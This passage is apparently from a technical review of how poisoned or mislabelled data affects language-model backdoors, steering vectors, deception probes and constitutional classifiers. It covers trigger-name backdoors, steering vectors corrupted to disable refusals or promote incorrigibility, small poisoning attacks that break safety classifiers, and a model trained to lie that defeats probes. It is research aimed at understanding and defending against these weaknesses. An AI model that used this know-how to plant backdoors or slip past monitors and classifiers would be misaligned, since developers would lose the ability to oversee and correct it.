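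For the persona, the poisoned examples paired requests from Michael with obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, while the clean examples paired other users' requests with names from the same book that are still in use. The 71.9% is probably too high, because the automatic judge was lenient. A reviewer manually checked 220 of the Gemma model's answers that the judge had marked as nineteenth-century and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them.

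For the image classifier, the researchers put a white patch on images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. They tested whether the patch also made the classifier misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the error rate sixfold. Adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it slightly, to 6.2%.

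The last row of the table, on inoculation prompting, has the smallest effect but bears most directly on safety. Developers whose training data contains bad behaviour can add an instruction that asks for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well when the instruction is absent. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating examples, the added instruction was to care only about passing the grading script. A model trained only on those examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model.

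They then replaced 80% of the bad examples with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt. The misalignment rate under the instruction more than doubled, to 15.7%. Under the ordinary prompt it was 4.5%, so a test without the instruction would have missed the problem. The dataset stayed the same size, so extra training cannot explain the rise. The figures are slightly inflated because they come from the worst point in each run; even models trained only on clean data reached 5.4% by this measure.

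A minimum number of poisoned examples still applies. With 100,000 clean lists, the share of German answers to Michael at the end of training was:

| Poisoned lists | German answers |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18% |
| 650 | 33% |
| 1,500 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 72% |

This is a threshold in the number of examples, with most of the rise between 400 and 1,500. It depends partly on batch size. At the usual batch size of 128, only one of three further runs with 500 poisoned lists produced any German. Batches of 64 or fewer never did, and batches of 256 produced a clear effect in two of three runs. The effect began at roughly the batch size where each batch contained one poisoned list on average. Mixing 500 poisoned lists with more clean ones also weakened the effect. The highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.

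The sequential-updates hypothesis would predict the opposite for small batches, since they spread the same poisoned data over more updates. One poisoned example per batch also can't be a general requirement, because the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset would average one per batch only if each batch held a billion tokens. The difference is probably due to the strength of the signal. A planted document full of gibberish shows the whole behaviour, whereas a list of numbers carries only a faint trace of the German instruction, which a run of clean updates might erase before the next poisoned example arrives.

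Repetition also complicates comparisons between these numbers. The German experiments made ten passes through the data, so 500 poisoned lists meant 5,000 exposures. When Clarke and colleagues used 50,000 different poisoned lists and a million clean ones once each, the result was similar to ten passes through a tenth of the data.

### Task or trigger

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits a weighted sum of features to data while penalising large weights. Their model has two features. The task feature is present whenever the prompt asks for a list of numbers, and the trigger feature is present whenever it contains the name Michael. Each makes some contribution to the trait, here the tendency towards German:

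- In a poisoned list, both features are present and the trait is 1, so the two contributions should add up to 1.
- In a clean list, only the task is present and the trait is 0, so the task's contribution should be 0.
- In an ordinary chat with Michael, only the trigger is present, so the trigger's contribution alone determines the answer.

The penalty has the same effect as adding imaginary examples without the trait: a examples with only the task feature and c examples with only the trigger feature. The name is one word in a long prompt, so its signal is weak and needs a large weight to have any influence. The penalty therefore bears more heavily on the trigger, and c is much larger than a. With p poisoned examples and m clean ones, the expected contribution of the trigger is

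L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The task's contribution is L multiplied by c/(a + qm). Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned lists and q = 1, those values give:

| Clean lists | Contribution of the task | Contribution of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
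| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean lists, the task and the name always occur together, so the data cannot show which one produces the trait. Attributing the trait to the task incurs a smaller penalty, so it is attributed almost entirely to the task. An ordinary chat contains no request for numbers, so no German appears. Each clean list is evidence that the task does not produce the trait, so more of the trait is attributed to the name. The final 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, but this is little evidence for the explanation, because the constants are only illustrative and L is not a rate of German answers.

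The formula also accounts for other results. Unrelated clean data has a q of 0 and leaves the trigger's contribution at 0.03. Even with unlimited clean data, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/p), so more clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples. In a dataset of fixed size, L peaks at an intermediate share of √q/(1 + √q), which is at most one half. The measured peaks, 30% in the first experiment and 35% in a repeat, would require a q of only 0.2 to 0.3. That seems low for clean lists of the same kind, although the position of the peak is uncertain.

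The same reasoning may explain why scarce clean data made Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoors easy to notice. Their tests without the trigger used the same kind of task as the training data. If the model associates the harmful action with the task instead of the trigger, such a test reveals the mistake immediately. In the German experiment, the same mistake goes unnoticed because the test questions have nothing to do with lists of numbers. Whether poisoned data by itself looks harmless or alarming may depend on how closely the test resembles the data.

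Measurements of the models' activations support the explanation. In a model trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved slightly in the direction associated with German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. In a model trained on the mixture, they moved about six times as far in that direction when the prompt mentioned Michael, and hardly at all when it did not.

The regression model fails in other ways. With the constants above, poisoned data alone can never raise the trigger's contribution past 0.03, yet Gemma gave German answers to Michael at a peak rate of 76% after training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, and 100% after 200,000. The regression model has no batches, so it cannot explain the effect of batch size. It also does not account for the training algorithm, although replacing the usual one with plain gradient descent eliminated the German backdoor in Gemma. Finally,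 it does not explain the sudden start between 400 and 500 poisoned lists, where the upper limit on L rises only from 0.21 to 0.25.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

An earlier paper, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), proposes that the amount of poison a classifier can tolerate depends on how much clean data its task requires. For an input whose correct label is the most likely one, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can predict that label with at least a fixed probability. The paper conjectures that an adversary can reduce any learning method's chance of a correct prediction to that of random guessing by inserting and removing, on average, at most about N/n examples in a training set of size N.

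"About" means up to a constant factor. The theory assumes that the adversary knows how the clean data is distributed, and it excludes learning methods that ignore their data. If a task takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, no defence can protect a training set of a million examples against much more than 1,000 changes, or 0.1%. The maximum share of bad data that any method can withstand falls as the task gets harder.

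The reasoning is that if one in n examples in a dataset is bad, a sample of n examples will contain one bad example on average. If at least n examples are needed to reveal the right answer, none of them can be bad. Wang and colleagues proved the relationship for three idealised tasks: matching groups of inputs to labels, memorising unrelated labels, and separating classes that follow bell curves. It remains a conjecture for tasks in general.

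They also argue that a known defence comes within a constant factor of this limit. The defence divides the training set into N/n parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose a million examples make 1,000 parts, and 800 models vote for the right label and 200 for a wrong one. A planted example can affect only the part it falls into, so an attacker needs at least 300 planted examples to force a tie. Ten times as much data would make ten times as many parts, and the attacker would need ten times as many planted examples.

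The conjecture is compatible with the results of Souly and colleagues, even though it allows the tolerable number of bad examples to grow with the dataset. In their experiments, that number stayed constant while the dataset grew more than twentyfold. The conjecture sets an upper limit for the best possible defence, and ordinary training may fall far short of it. A model trained in the usual way learns from every document, including 250 bad ones that contradict nothing else in the data, and has no mechanism like voting to limit their effect.

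Clarke and colleagues' results are also compatible with the exact statement of the lethal dose conjecture, though not with what its name suggests. In toxicology, a lethal dose is an amount beyond which more poison does more harm. The conjecture is only that some attack of a given size succeeds, so it does not rule out a dataset that produces a backdoor at 30% poisoned and none at 100%.

None of these experiments tests the conjecture, because they used ordinary training and never measured n. A counterexample would be a defence that reliably withstands far more than N/n changes. The theory implies that a fixed number of planted documents should become easier to resist as datasets grow, provided the training method exploits the extra data. For a language model, the voting defence would mean training many separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.

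## Steering vectors computed from corrupted examples

A developer computes a steering vector by averaging, without training anything, so simple algebra predicts much of what bad examples do to it. Wrong labels mainly shorten the vector, which weakens its effect. Examples of some other behaviour also change its direction, so the developer unknowingly steers the model towards or away from that behaviour.

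### From example pairs to a vector

In the standard method, each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. For each answer, the developer records the model's activations at one layer, a stage in the model's processing, as a list of several thousand numbers. The steering vector is v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average of the activations for answers that show the behaviour and μ₋ is the average for the others. While the model writes, the developer adds αv to its activations at that layer, where α sets the strength.

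Averaging is simple and has a theoretical advantage. According to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the difference of means recovers the intended vector in an idealised case where common alternatives often get its direction or length wrong.

Bad examples can change both properties. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

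### Three kinds of bad example

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs used to compute steering vectors for six behaviours, including power-seeking, survival instinct and incorrigibility (resistance to having one's goals corrected). They used three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with 800 training pairs and 200 test questions per behaviour, and ran each setting three times. Their main score was the gap between the model's logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that does not. They chose the multiplier α using clean data and then kept it fixed, so a shorter vector meant weaker steering.

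Replacing pairs with strings of random characters had little effect on most behaviours. Swapping the two answers in a pair, which mislabels both, clearly weakened steering for most behaviours once it affected more than about 20% of pairs.

The researchers also replaced pairs with examples of one of the other five behaviours. If the two behaviours had roughly opposite steering vectors, the intended effect weakened and the score for the injected behaviour rose. If the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller and less consistent, and steering sometimes improved. In a few cases the injected behaviour's score rose in the 3-billion-parameter model but not in the larger ones. Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering mostly withstands corruption of 10–20% but can deteriorate sharply beyond that.

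### Shorter vectors and turned vectors

Suppose random text replaces a share ε of the pairs. The random text shows neither the behaviour nor its absence, so it pulls both averages towards the same point, r. The average μ₊ becomes (1 − ε)μ₊ + εr, and μ₋ becomes (1 − ε)μ₋ + εr. Subtracting the second from the first cancels r and leaves (1 − ε)v.

When a fraction ε of the answers are swapped, the first average becomes (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ and the second becomes (1 − ε)μ₋ + εμ₊. Their difference is (1 − 2ε)v, the same shrinkage that random flips cause in preference data. The vector keeps its direction, but its length falls to 0.6 of the original when 20% of the answers are swapped and to 0.2 when 40% are.

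Corrupting 40% of the examples with random text also leaves a length of 0.6, so it should do about as much damage as swapping the answers in 20% of them, which is roughly what the experiment found. Measurements of the vectors agree with the algebra. Neither kind of corruption changed the direction much, but both reduced the length along the clean vector, and swapping reduced it more.

Examples of another behaviour, with a steering vector w of its own, produce the mixture (1 − ε)v + εw. If v and w both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, then

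length along v = 1 − ε(1 − c), and length along w = c + ε(1 − c).

The mixture gains as much along w as it loses along v. With 30% of the pairs replaced, the formulas give:

| Similarity of v and w | Length along v | Cosine with v | Length along w, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.67 → −0.17 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0 → 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.86 |

The first row uses the similarity Anderson and colleagues measured between willingness to coordinate with other AIs (the intended behaviour) and incorrigibility (the injected one). The mixture has a length of √(0.7² + 0.3² − 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.67) ≈ 0.55. Its component along v is 0.50, so the cosine of the angle between the mixture and v is 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.91, which gives an angle of about 24 degrees.

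The last column suggests that the injected behaviour can become more common even when the vector doesn't promote it. The clean vector for coordination strongly suppresses incorrigibility, and the corrupted one mostly stops suppressing it. On these assumptions, the corrupted vector would start to promote incorrigibility only if more than 40% of the pairs were bad. If the injected behaviour were unrelated to coordination, the vector would start to promote it from the first bad pair.

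A developer can compensate for a shortened vector by raising α, but this does not correct a change in the vector's direction. In the first row, doubling α restores the full push towards coordination, but the push against incorrigibility reaches only 0.34, half its original strength. This may be why Anderson and colleagues found injected behaviours more harmful than swapped answers, even though swapping 30% of pairs leaves only 0.40 of the intended length, less than injection does. The injected vector may also have been longer than the intended one, which would increase its influence.

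Rotating a steering vector slightly often does little harm. When the researchers rotated the vector by adding artificial outliers directly to the activations, steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

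### From length to behaviour

A vector's length shrinks linearly as answers are swapped, but the model's behaviour need not change linearly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as α increases, and finds mostly the same shape in real models. Shortening a vector has the same effect as lowering α, so corruption moves the model back down this curve.

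Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 10% of answers without steering and 95% with a clean vector, and that the log-odds of the behaviour rise in proportion to the vector's length. Swapped answers would then have these effects:

| Pairs swapped | Length of vector | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 87% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 71% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 46% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 24% |
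| 50% | 0 | 10% |

The first 10% of swaps causes a drop of 8 percentage points, and the third 10% causes a drop of 25. A developer who starts near the top of the S-shaped curve therefore sees the damage accelerate, although nothing special happens to the vector at 20%. Anderson and colleagues probably started near the top, since they chose the largest α at which the effect of steering was still rising. Their tolerance of 10–20% is better read as the flat part of a smooth curve than as a threshold.

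Corruption that shortens the steering vector could even help if α is too large. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a model towards 50 behaviours. They found that as α increased, the target trait usually grew stronger up to a moderate α and then weakened, while the answers became steadily less coherent. If α is past this peak, shortening the vector would move the model back towards it.

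General ability tests are unlikely to reveal a shortened steering vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that, for small α, steering worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text in proportion to α², so a vector at 0.6 of its original length does 36% as much of this damage. Anderson and colleagues gave steered models 100 general-knowledge questions and found that corruption hardly changed the scores.

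Some developers rescale every steering vector to a standard length, which removes the effect of shrinkage. With unlimited data, the rescaled vector would point the right way at any swap rate below 50% and the opposite way above it, so rescaling would replace a gradual decline with a phase transition. This prediction is untested, because Anderson and colleagues only tried swap rates up to 40% and did not rescale.

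With limited data, the direction becomes unreliable before swaps reach 50%, because swaps shrink v without reducing the scatter of the examples around it. Braun found that for most of 36 behaviours, a vector computed from 150 clean pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. As with flipped preferences, swaps multiply the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which raises 150 to about 420 at 20% swaps and 3,750 at 40%. Extra data makes the direction more reliable but cannot restore the vector's length. When Anderson and colleagues repeated some experiments with 8,068 training pairs, results varied much less between runs, but corruption did about as much damage as before.

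### An average with a breakdown point of zero

Steering tolerates some corruption even though it relies on the mean, which has a breakdown point of 0. That figure assumes bad values can be arbitrarily large. The bad examples in a steering dataset are texts that the model converts into activations, and these normally lie about as far from the average as the activations of good examples.

If every bad point lies within distance R of the honest points' average, a share ε of bad points can shift the overall average by at most εR. A single bad point among 800 can therefore shift it by at most R/800. To shift the average as far as 240 bad points (30%) could at distance R, a single point would have to lie at distance 240R, where even a crude check would find it.

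Simulations show the same proportional growth. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) tested the mean on data with added outliers that all lay in one direction, and the mean's error grew almost linearly between 0% and 40% contamination.

The damage can be large even when it is bounded. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, point out that in d dimensions, data with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension typically lie about √d from their mean. An attacker can put a tight cluster of bad points at that distance, where none stands out individually. With 4,096 dimensions the distance is 64, so a cluster containing 10% of the data can shift the mean by about 6.4 standard deviations. Ordinary labelling errors are not concentrated in this way.

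### Means that resist outliers

The most direct repair is to replace the two averages with estimates that resist bad points. Anderson and colleagues tried several and had the most success with a method from Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*:

1. Estimate a preliminary centre from part of the data. To do this, split that part into chunks, average each chunk and take the median of those averages in every dimension.
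2. Discard the points furthest from this centre.
3. Use the remaining points to correct the centre.

Lee and Valiant proved that the method is close to optimal for independent samples from a single distribution, but their proof does not cover planted data. In the version that Anderson and Phillips adapted for corrupted data, the developer has to guess ε, the share of bad points, to set how many points to discard.

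When the corruption was random text, the method matched a vector computed from the good examples alone at up to 30% corruption. When answers were swapped, it nearly matched that vector except at 40% corruption, mainly by restoring the steering vector's length. It also removed most of the effect of injected behaviours whose vectors opposed the intended one. It did almost no harm on clean data.

The weakness at 40% has a plausible geometric explanation. Let g be the distance between μ₊ and μ₋. After swaps, the preliminary centre of the positive examples lies about εg from the honest average and (1 − ε)g from the average of the swapped examples. If both groups are equally scattered, the swapped examples' average squared distance from the centre is larger by

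(1 − ε)²g² − ε²g² = (1 − 2ε)g².

This difference is only 0.2g² at 40% contamination and zero at 50%. At 40%, discarding the furthest points removes many good examples along with the bad ones.

The method can make the corruption worse when the injected behaviour resembles the intended one. When the intended behaviour was wealth-seeking and the injected one was power-seeking, the method treated good examples as outliers and turned the vector further towards power-seeking. Similar behaviours have a small g, so distance hardly separates the two groups. If the injected examples are also less scattered, they lie closer to the centre than the good ones and the method keeps them. Across pairs of similar behaviours, Anderson and colleagues found that the method usually still reduced the injected effect, but often weakened the intended one slightly.

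Most of the other robust methods gave almost the same vector as the ordinary mean. One of them, quantum entropy scoring, often found no outliers at all. The researchers suggest that activations do not follow the bell curves these methods assume and that the datasets are too small. In theory, these methods need on the order of d/ε² examples, which is about 400,000 for d = 4,096 dimensions and ε = 10% corruption. The larger dataset had only 8,068 pairs.

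Resistance to extreme outliers also does not guarantee a better estimate when the outliers are moderate. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, withstands a large share of arbitrarily distant points. But *Euclidean Distance-Based Flow Matching* (2026) points out that the ordinary mean of a contaminated dataset can be closer to the true mean.

### How far the safe range extends

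Anderson and colleagues deliberately chose behaviours that steer well with clean data, so other behaviours may tolerate less than 10–20% corrupted examples. Braun found that steering works best when the differences between paired answers all point in similar directions. For the least steerable behaviours, these differences pointed in widely varying directions, some nearly at right angles to the steering vector. Vectors for such behaviours also need more examples to become stable, which leaves less room for bad ones.

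The separation between the two groups of activations also matters. In Braun's *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the groups were clearly separate for easily steered behaviours and overlapped for the others. But Bas and Novak found no correlation between separation and success across their 50 behaviours. They may disagree because Braun divided the gap between the groups by their spread, while Bas and Novak used the raw gap. A developer who wants to judge how much corruption a vector can tolerate should therefore look at the consistency of the examples as well as the vector's length.

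Correctly labelled data can also produce a bad vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) built vectors for ten concepts, using examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. An ordinary mean-based vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. They rescaled all vectors to the same length, so shrinkage cannot explain the loss.

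Discarding outliers would probably not help here, because most of the examples share the topic. Xenos and colleagues instead keep only the directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. With the same skewed data, this gave a score of 0.543 and a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the topic. The method needs labelled examples of several other concepts, but no topic labels.

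A deliberate attacker may need to change much less than 10–20% of the data. According to *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, replacing 4–6% of the tokens in a steering dataset can make the resulting vector disable a model's refusals while preserving its intended effect on harmless prompts. Because this percentage counts tokens rather than pairs, the edits could be spread across nearly every pair. A limit on the share of bad pairs would then offer no protection.

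## Probes, constitutional classifiers and data filters trained on faulty labels

Probes, constitutional classifiers and data filters are all detectors that score items and act when a score passes a cut-off. A probe raises an alarm, a classifier blocks a message and a filter discards a document. Wrong labels in the training data disturb the ranking of items, though the ranking can remain accurate despite a large share of random errors. Developers choose the cut-off using a set of examples called calibration data. Wrong labels in this data move the cut-off, which can fail when fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

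Researchers usually measure a ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed one. It does not depend on the cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off does not lower it.

### Linear probes and chance errors

Researchers first used probes to study what information a model's activations contain and have recently begun using them as safety monitors, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained linear probes by running a language model on labelled texts and recording its activations at one layer on each text's last token. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for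 the other. An S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability, and a penalty on large weights discourages memorisation. The points where the probability is 50% form a flat boundary between the two classes.

Random label flips pull these probabilities towards 50%, as they do with preference labels. If an item is harmful with probability p and the flip rate is ε, it carries the label "harmful" with probability q, where q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). When ε is below 50%, the order of the items and the boundary stay the same, so a sufficiently flexible detector with unlimited data can recover the boundary. Logistic regression has a weaker guarantee, because flips distort the S-shaped curve it assumes and can tilt the fitted boundary if the data are lopsided.

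A fixed cut-off elsewhere on the scale is less safe. Suppose a probe's score is the probability that an item's recorded label is positive, and the probe raises an alarm at 0.8. With 10% of the training labels flipped, an item needs an 87.5% probability of being truly positive to reach that score. With 20% flipped, it needs 100%. With more than 20% flipped, the probe never raises an alarm, even though it still ranks items correctly.

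One-sided labelling errors also shift the effective threshold of a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5. If annotators mark 20% of harmful items as harmless and make no other mistakes, an item needs a 62.5% true probability of being harmful to be flagged. At a 40% error rate it needs 83%, and at 50% it needs 100%. A developer can fix this by choosing a new cut-off on correctly labelled data.

### What label-flipping experiments found

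Kantamneni and colleagues came closest to directly testing how faulty labels affect probes. They trained probes on 113 datasets, flipping training labels at eleven rates from 0% to 50%, and tested them on correct labels. They mainly compared ordinary probes with probes built on a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The sparse features gave no meaningful advantage at any flip rate.

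In an earlier blog post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reported that, on the datasets they plotted, probes trained on 1,024 examples kept following the true labels as the share of flipped labels rose, until their performance dropped sharply. The post also reported that probes on sparse features tolerated more flipped labels, but the full paper withdrew this conclusion. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did find an advantage for sparse features under label noise when it built detectors of personal data for the retailer Rakuten, so the advantage may depend on the task.

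The sharp fall could come from a smooth loss of effective data rather than a phase transition. As with preference labels, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the amount of data needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)². So 1,024 examples are equivalent to about 369 clean ones at 20% flips, 164 at 30%, 41 at 40% and 10 at 45%. If a task needs only a few dozen clean examples, its probe will work well until about 40% of labels are flipped and then deteriorate quickly.

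Memorisation may make the probes' performance fall at a lower level of contamination. The activations in these experiments had about 3,500 dimensions, more than the number of training examples, so a linear probe can almost always find weights that reproduce every label, right or wrong. Only the penalty on large weights limits this.

Memorised errors are also harder to count. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes an audit that estimates the share of wrong labels in an image classifier's training data. For models trained for two passes through one standard dataset, the estimate was within 1.7 percentage points of the true share, at error rates from 0% to 58%. After 40 passes, when the models reproduced almost all their training labels, the estimate was too low.

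There is little direct evidence about safety probes. The datasets in the blog post cover truthfulness and hate speech, but also subjects such as the occupations of historical figures. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained deception probes on 3,000 to 152,980 rows of data, half honest and half deceptive, in an experiment that varied the amount of data. Label quality was a practical problem there too. The judge model refused, gave an unreadable answer or was cut off on some test steps, so the researchers had to count those labels as unknown. No published curve seems to show how a deception probe performs as the share of wrong labels in its training data rises.

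### Errors tied to content

Real annotators make more mistakes on some kinds of item than on others. If the flip rate depends on the content x, the formula becomes

q(x) − ½ = (1 − 2ε(x))(p(x) − ½).

The boundary is safe only if ε(x) stays below 50% for every kind of content. Suppose 2% of items are threats phrased as jokes, and annotators mislabel 80% of them. These mislabelled threats are only 1.6% of the data, but a probe that can recognise joking threats will learn to classify them as harmless. More data labelled the same way would reinforce this error.

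A probe can fail this way even when every label is correct. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer always match, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be learning either.

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe for the true bit, trained on ally conversations, had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The comparison does not fully isolate the cause, because the mixed training set was also about twice as large. Jayabahu tested only training sets with no rival conversations or about half,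 so the results do not show how few would be enough.

Testing on more data of the same kind cannot expose the problem. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored 100% on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The game is much simpler than real deception, and the prompt states the secret bit, but the ambiguity could arise wherever a developer has examples only of honest behaviour.

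Kantamneni and colleagues found a milder case in CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On held-out sentences whose labels the vote overturned, an ordinary probe trained on the original labels did considerably worse than a classifier that used a single grammar-related feature. The probe had apparently learned some of the annotators' habits along with the grammar. But the vote is an imperfect standard, and the blog post reports that it changed with the wording of the prompt.

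### Probes with a handful of positive examples

Developers may have thousands of examples of good behaviour and only a few confirmed examples of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with spam emails and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of equal numbers of each raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

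They did not test flipped labels, but their training method suggests that mislabelled positives would matter most when positives are rare. For linear probes, they gave the two classes equal total weight, so with five positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, each positive carries 10% of the total weight and each negative 0.03%. One mislabelled positive therefore counts as much as 350 mislabelled negatives. Checking all five positives by hand takes minutes and protects the ranking better than checking hundreds of negatives.

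Synthetic examples do not remove this weakness. Tyagi and Heimersheim asked a language model to write variations on their few positive examples. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 reduced performance. Variations on a wrong example would also be wrong, so adding them would not dilute the error.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

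Constitutional classifiers rely on synthetic data almost entirely. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic, an AI developer, trains them:

1. Staff write a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining school chemistry is permitted and obtaining restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category, and another removes accidental refusals.
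3. Further models translate and paraphrase these examples and add known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
4. Developers fine-tune one language model to screen inputs and another to screen outputs, adding ordinary harmless conversations to the training data.

Each text is labeled with the category given to the first model. The label is wrong when the text does not match that category, for example when the model refuses to write a harmful answer and the refusal is labeled harmful. These errors may be close to random, but a mistake in the constitution mislabels a whole category and raises ε(x) to 100% for that kind of content.

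Leaving out harmless examples can do similar damage even when every label is correct. In an ablation, a test that removes one component, Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted categories is essential for limiting refusals of legitimate requests. The likely reason is the ambiguity in Jayabahu's game. If every chemistry example in the training data is harmful, a classifier can fit the labels by learning to recognise chemistry rather than harm.

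The output classifier scores an answer after every token and stops the answer if any score is above the cut-off, so small errors add up over long answers. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 0.01% chance of crossing the cut-off, the classifier would block about 10% of harmless 1,000-token answers. The effect would be smaller in practice because scores are strongly correlated from one token to the next, but a developer should still calibrate the cut-off on whole answers.

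Sharma and colleagues' improved system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals of real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Those figures come from carefully prepared data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that targeted contamination of 1% of a safety classifier's training data made the classifier fail almost completely on chosen subsets of inputs.

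### The breakdown point of a percentile

A developer who can tolerate only a few false alarms often sets the cut-off at a high percentile of the scores on harmless examples. Suppose the calibration set contains 10,000 items labelled harmless, and the developer wants to flag 0.5% of them. The cut-off then goes just below the 50th-highest score.

Suppose a share c of these items are really harmful, and the detector ranks every harmful item above every harmless one. With 25 mislabelled items (c = 0.25%), they take the top 25 places and the cut-off still falls among the harmless scores, so the detector catches everything harmful and raises only half as many false alarms as planned. With 100 mislabelled items (c = 1%), harmful items fill the top 50 places and the cut-off falls at their median score. If future harmful items score like the mislabelled ones, the detector misses half of them.

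For a target rate α, the share of harmful items the detector catches is

1 if c ≤ α, and α/c if c > α.

The breakdown point of this cut-off is therefore α, here 0.5%. About nine mislabelled negatives out of 1,750 emails are enough to use up the whole allowance, though so few would hardly affect how a spam probe ranks emails.

The sharp corner at c = α requires a perfect ranking. The last column of this table uses a detector whose scores follow two overlapping bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless items and 3 for harmful ones:

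| Share mislabelled (c) | Caught, perfect ranking | Caught, overlapping scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 66% |
| 0.25% | 100% | 62% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.75% | 67% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 43% |
| 2% | 25% | 24% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |

The weaker detector declines gradually from the start, while the perfect one is unaffected until contamination reaches 0.5%, then loses half its detections by 1%. Better detectors therefore fail more abruptly. At high contamination the two perform alike, because α/c caps the detection rate of any detector that scores future harmful items the same way as the mislabelled ones.

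Errors in the other direction do little harm. If a developer wrongly excludes 1% of the harmless items from the calibration set, and these all have low scores, the false-alarm rate barely changes. Mislabelled harmful items also do less damage if they score lower than typical harmful items, which is plausible if annotators missed them because they were subtle.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) studied the same problem for detectors of unusual data in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*. They proved an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, which is (α − c)/(1 − c) for a perfect ranking when c is below α. They also measured the loss in detections on six image datasets, using detectors with imperfect rankings. At a target of 1% false alarms, clean calibration data let the detector catch 1.17 times as many outliers as data with 1% contamination, 1.55 times as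 many as data with 3% and 1.96 times as many as data with 5%. At a target of 3%, the ratios were 1.06, 1.24 and 1.45.

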